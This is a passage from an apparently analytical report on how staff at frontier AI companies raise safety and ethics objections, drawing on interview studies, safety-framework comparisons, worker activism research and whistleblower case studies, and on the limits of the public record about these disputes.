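Participants suggested other reasons for the divide. Company leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, while academics who raised it risked looking like cranks. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, and these companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their models can do.

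Google's launch of Bard fits MacKenzie's prediction, because two reviewers wanted to block it and senior leaders went ahead. Google's earlier refusal to release its chatbots does not fit, because the builders wanted a release and the executives had doubts. Both cases make sense if people's doubts depend on their job rather than their distance from the technology. Reviewers look for failures, while builders spend more of their time getting a system to work.

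### Ethics staff and launch dates

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at public talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those interviewed refused to be recorded. One of the study's four authors worked at Google.

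The ethics staff said their colleagues were mostly friendly, but that they had little authority to make anyone change a product. Product managers controlled the time and money. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when any serious change threatened the launch date. Companies also rewarded measurable results such as revenue and monthly users, so ethics staff had to show harm in numbers that they usually couldn't get. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

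Some staff adapted by presenting ethical problems as product faults. One of them rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make something better. This approach may work for a model that gives biased answers, but it is less useful when a model is dangerous because it works well.

Ali and colleagues use a refined version of Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling, which distinguishes companies that don't follow their policies from companies that follow them without achieving their purpose. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was especially prone to the second problem because the results are hard to measure. An auditor who checks only that a company completed its safety reviews would miss the second problem.

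Comparisons of safety frameworks can't detect either problem, because they grade what companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. A company that combined the best parts of all of them would score only a little over half, which is still far above the median. xAI's framework got 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, because it promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. A few months later, former employees complained anonymously that xAI neglected safety, which could be true even if the score was accurate.

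The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on protecting model weights. Meyer and Rowan would expect this pattern, because outsiders can check a watermark much more easily than a company's internal security. However, a company with good security may also have reasons not to describe it.

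OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team is a good example of the gap between policy and practice. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a poor example of this, because the company closed the gap openly by changing the policy. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described reviews that seemed to work. Their companies required an assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive cases to a committee. OpenAI's new review before internal deployment has a similar advantage, because it happens before a public launch date can put pressure on the reviewers.

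### How exceptions become normal

None of these studies followed one team's decisions over years, as Vaughan did using NASA's records, so the evidence on whether AI companies came to accept warning signs comes from the episodes described in this report. OpenAI's shrinking testing times fit her theory best. Staff regretted the rushed tests of GPT-4o, but some testers of o3 had even less time a year later. Rushed testing was becoming normal, although better automation may explain part of the reduction in time.

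Ali and colleagues' finding about reorganisations suggests that this could happen faster at an AI company than at NASA, because people who join a team after a rushed test may not know that their predecessors considered it an exception.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better counterexample than the company's pause after the Hugging Face attack. Organisations often tighten their rules after an accident, but with GPT-6.1, OpenAI acted on its researchers' concerns before the model reached the public.

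One such decision is little evidence of how the next will go. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, argues that a good safety culture makes it legitimate for junior people to overrule senior ones or refuse to proceed. It also warns that managers cannot install a culture like a component. To apply that standard, outsiders would need to know whether the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 could have stopped it if the executives had disagreed with them.

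### Which objections succeed

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Few details connect the respondents to frontier AI, and their most common concern was military use. But the study is unusually specific about what happened after someone objected.

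Objections were harder to resolve the more of the business they challenged. Bugs were the easiest to fix, followed by deliberate features, whole products, and finally the company's reason for existing. When one engineer reported a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. Another, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in complaining because the only remedy would have been to close the business.

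Threats to leave had mixed results. When one engineer refused to help rush out an update to hospital software, the managers reconsidered. A client cancelled a project after a contractor resigned from it. In another case, an engineer turned down work, the company hired someone else, and the engineer wished they had taken the work and done it badly. People with savings and no dependants could take such risks more easily than immigrants whose visas depended on a job, some of whom would have had to find new work quickly or leave the country.

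The engineers volunteered for the study and described events from memory, so it cannot show how common such concerns are. A separate survey suggests they are widespread. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though most of those with regrets presumably never went to a journalist.

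The argument over Claude Fable 5 fits Widder and colleagues' ranking well. Anthropic quickly changed a feature by making its hidden limit visible, but it kept the limit itself, which was part of its strategy. The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring does not fit the ranking, because former employees challenged who should control the entire company and still won an important concession. They succeeded because two attorneys general could block the plan, and an ally with that power can help win demands that managers would otherwise reject.

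### Acting together

Only one of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed had tried to organise a union, and that person was doing it alone. Formal unions are rare in this kind of work. IPS Journal's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it too* reports union membership of 1.3% in professional and technical services. Technology workers have still won some disputes by acting together.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019. The best-known success was at Google in 2018, when 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military AI programme, and the company said two months later that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributed these successes partly to a shared professional culture and partly to bargaining power, since the workers were hard to replace and companies like Google depended on the goodwill of consumers.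 Non-disclosure agreements and the lack of unions weakened the workers' position.

Belfield thought AI workers' bargaining power might shrink if universities trained many more AI specialists. By 2026, AI itself had become another possible replacement for staff. Six people interviewed by Field and colleagues raised the loss of jobs or human relevance, and one academic expected companies to need fewer researchers. If that happens, staff will lose bargaining power just as automated research makes their objections more important.

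In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) studied 25 collective actions about AI between 2010 and 2020, drawn from an archive of more than 300 in the technology industry. They divide a dispute into three stages: someone identifies a harm, managers decide what to do about it, and workers may respond collectively if they disagree. The archive contains no case in which managers identified the harm first, but managers who spotted a problem and fixed it would have given nobody a reason to protest, so those cases would not appear in it.

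Workers claimed a say on three grounds:

- The system harmed them, as when delivery apps sent drivers along dangerous routes.
- They objected to how the company used the products of their work.
- They knew the system well enough to see dangers that others could miss.

Ten of the 25 actions opposed particular contracts, which are convenient targets because everyone can see whether the company has cancelled them. Disputes over scaling usually lack such a clear test. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" relied mainly on their knowledge of AI development. A group of computer scientists, 14 of them AT&T employees, did the same in 1986 when they warned President Reagan that missile-defence software would be too unreliable. Executives can respond to such claims that they understand the system too. US labour law best protects workers who complain about harm to themselves, but AI researchers more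 often object on the other two grounds.

People who report wrongdoing on their own take a large risk. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined cases from several industries. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and only 13% reported anonymously. Reporting harmed the careers of between 43% and 57% of them. They tended to turn to more independent outside bodies as their cases went on, perhaps because internal channels had failed them. But complaints that companies resolve internally are much less likely to become well known.

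Departures have also had mixed effects on criticism inside companies. OpenAI lost internal critics when Anthropic's founders left, as Hirschman's original theory would predict. But objections inside Anthropic grew at first after Jacob Coxon left and publicly explained why.

### A community across rival companies

Some of the people in these disputes had more in common with staff at a competitor than with their own product managers. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that the AI safety field grew out of several overlapping groups, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. They examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people in the field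 share moral convictions and ways of deciding what is true, and carry these into companies, universities and policy organisations.

This helps explain how employees of competing companies could agree on one letter in July 2026, and why a proposal about readable reasoning moved so easily between Redwood Research and OpenAI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), discussing the study, notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture, in which people repeat one another's mistakes. If hundreds of signatories learned the same arguments from the same forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than hundreds of independent judgements would be.

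Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also suggests that these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths, along with its burdens, by working outside universities. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture.

A shared background doesn't make a claim false, though, and the attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what people had read beforehand. Ahmed and colleagues studied how a community forms and spreads its ideas, but they did not measure how many employees hold those ideas or show that the ideas changed a particular release.

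### How much competition explains

Competition clearly matters in these conflicts. In Ali and colleagues' interviews, it took the form of a launch date that leaders set to beat investors' expectations. The clearest example of competitive pressure is Google's change of standards after ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is hard to explain as a competitive move, because the company gave up a valuable contract while OpenAI signed its own agreement. The refusal could be called competitive if it was meant to protect Anthropic's reputation with staff and customers. But if any decision can be called competitive after the fact, the explanation doesn't predict much.

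In interviews by Field and colleagues, participants cited competition both as a reason for companies to keep their best models internal and as a reason to release them. Competition may therefore explain why executives feel pressure, but not which choice they make. That choice also depends on how much computing power and money a company has, and on who inside it can win an argument.

### What outsiders cannot see

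About one in seven of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to be interviewed, and Ali and colleagues had a similar rate. The interviews may make companies look worse than they are if unhappy people were more likely to accept, or better if confidentiality agreements kept the people who know most from talking. Nobody can tell from the interviews which effect is larger.

Promising anonymity does not remove the problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may hold back even from an outside reviewer, because all staff may share in the rewards of a release or because they fear breaching a contract. Readers also find it hard to judge whether several anonymous accounts are independent or come from friends with the same grievance. Documents are more reliable. When Vox obtained OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, they provided proof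 within days that former employees could not have given through their accounts alone.

The evidence also covers few companies. In Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's larger archive, 58% of actions took place at seven American corporations, and the researchers searched only English-language news. Most of the disputes since 2019 concern OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hire one another's staff and react to one another's releases, so the disputes are not independent tests of a theory. OpenAI may look the most troubled partly because it has had more leaks and a public trial. Fewer known disputes at another company could mean that it is better run or that it keeps more of them secret.

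Hindsight makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. When Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, investigators can probably find an earlier alert for almost any accident. To judge whether staff should have acted on it, investigators would also need to know how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The Challenger engineers made a related mistake when they left flights without O-ring damage off their charts.

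The largest distortion in the public record comes from disputes that end privately. Suppose employees raise 50 objections in a year. Managers accept 30, the objectors drop 15, and the other five reach the newspapers after managers reject them. The public sees only five objections, all rejected, although managers accepted 60%. The newspaper coverage would be the same if managers had accepted none and employees had dropped 45.

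Researchers could tell these situations apart if they recorded objections as staff raised them, before anyone knew how the model would turn out. The METR evaluators who now work inside Anthropic may be close enough to do this, but their job is to assess the company's risks, not to study how it makes decisions. Companies also have little reason to publish such records. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure even for reporting on models that companies use internally, and they note that such reports could reveal a company's research strategy to rivals.
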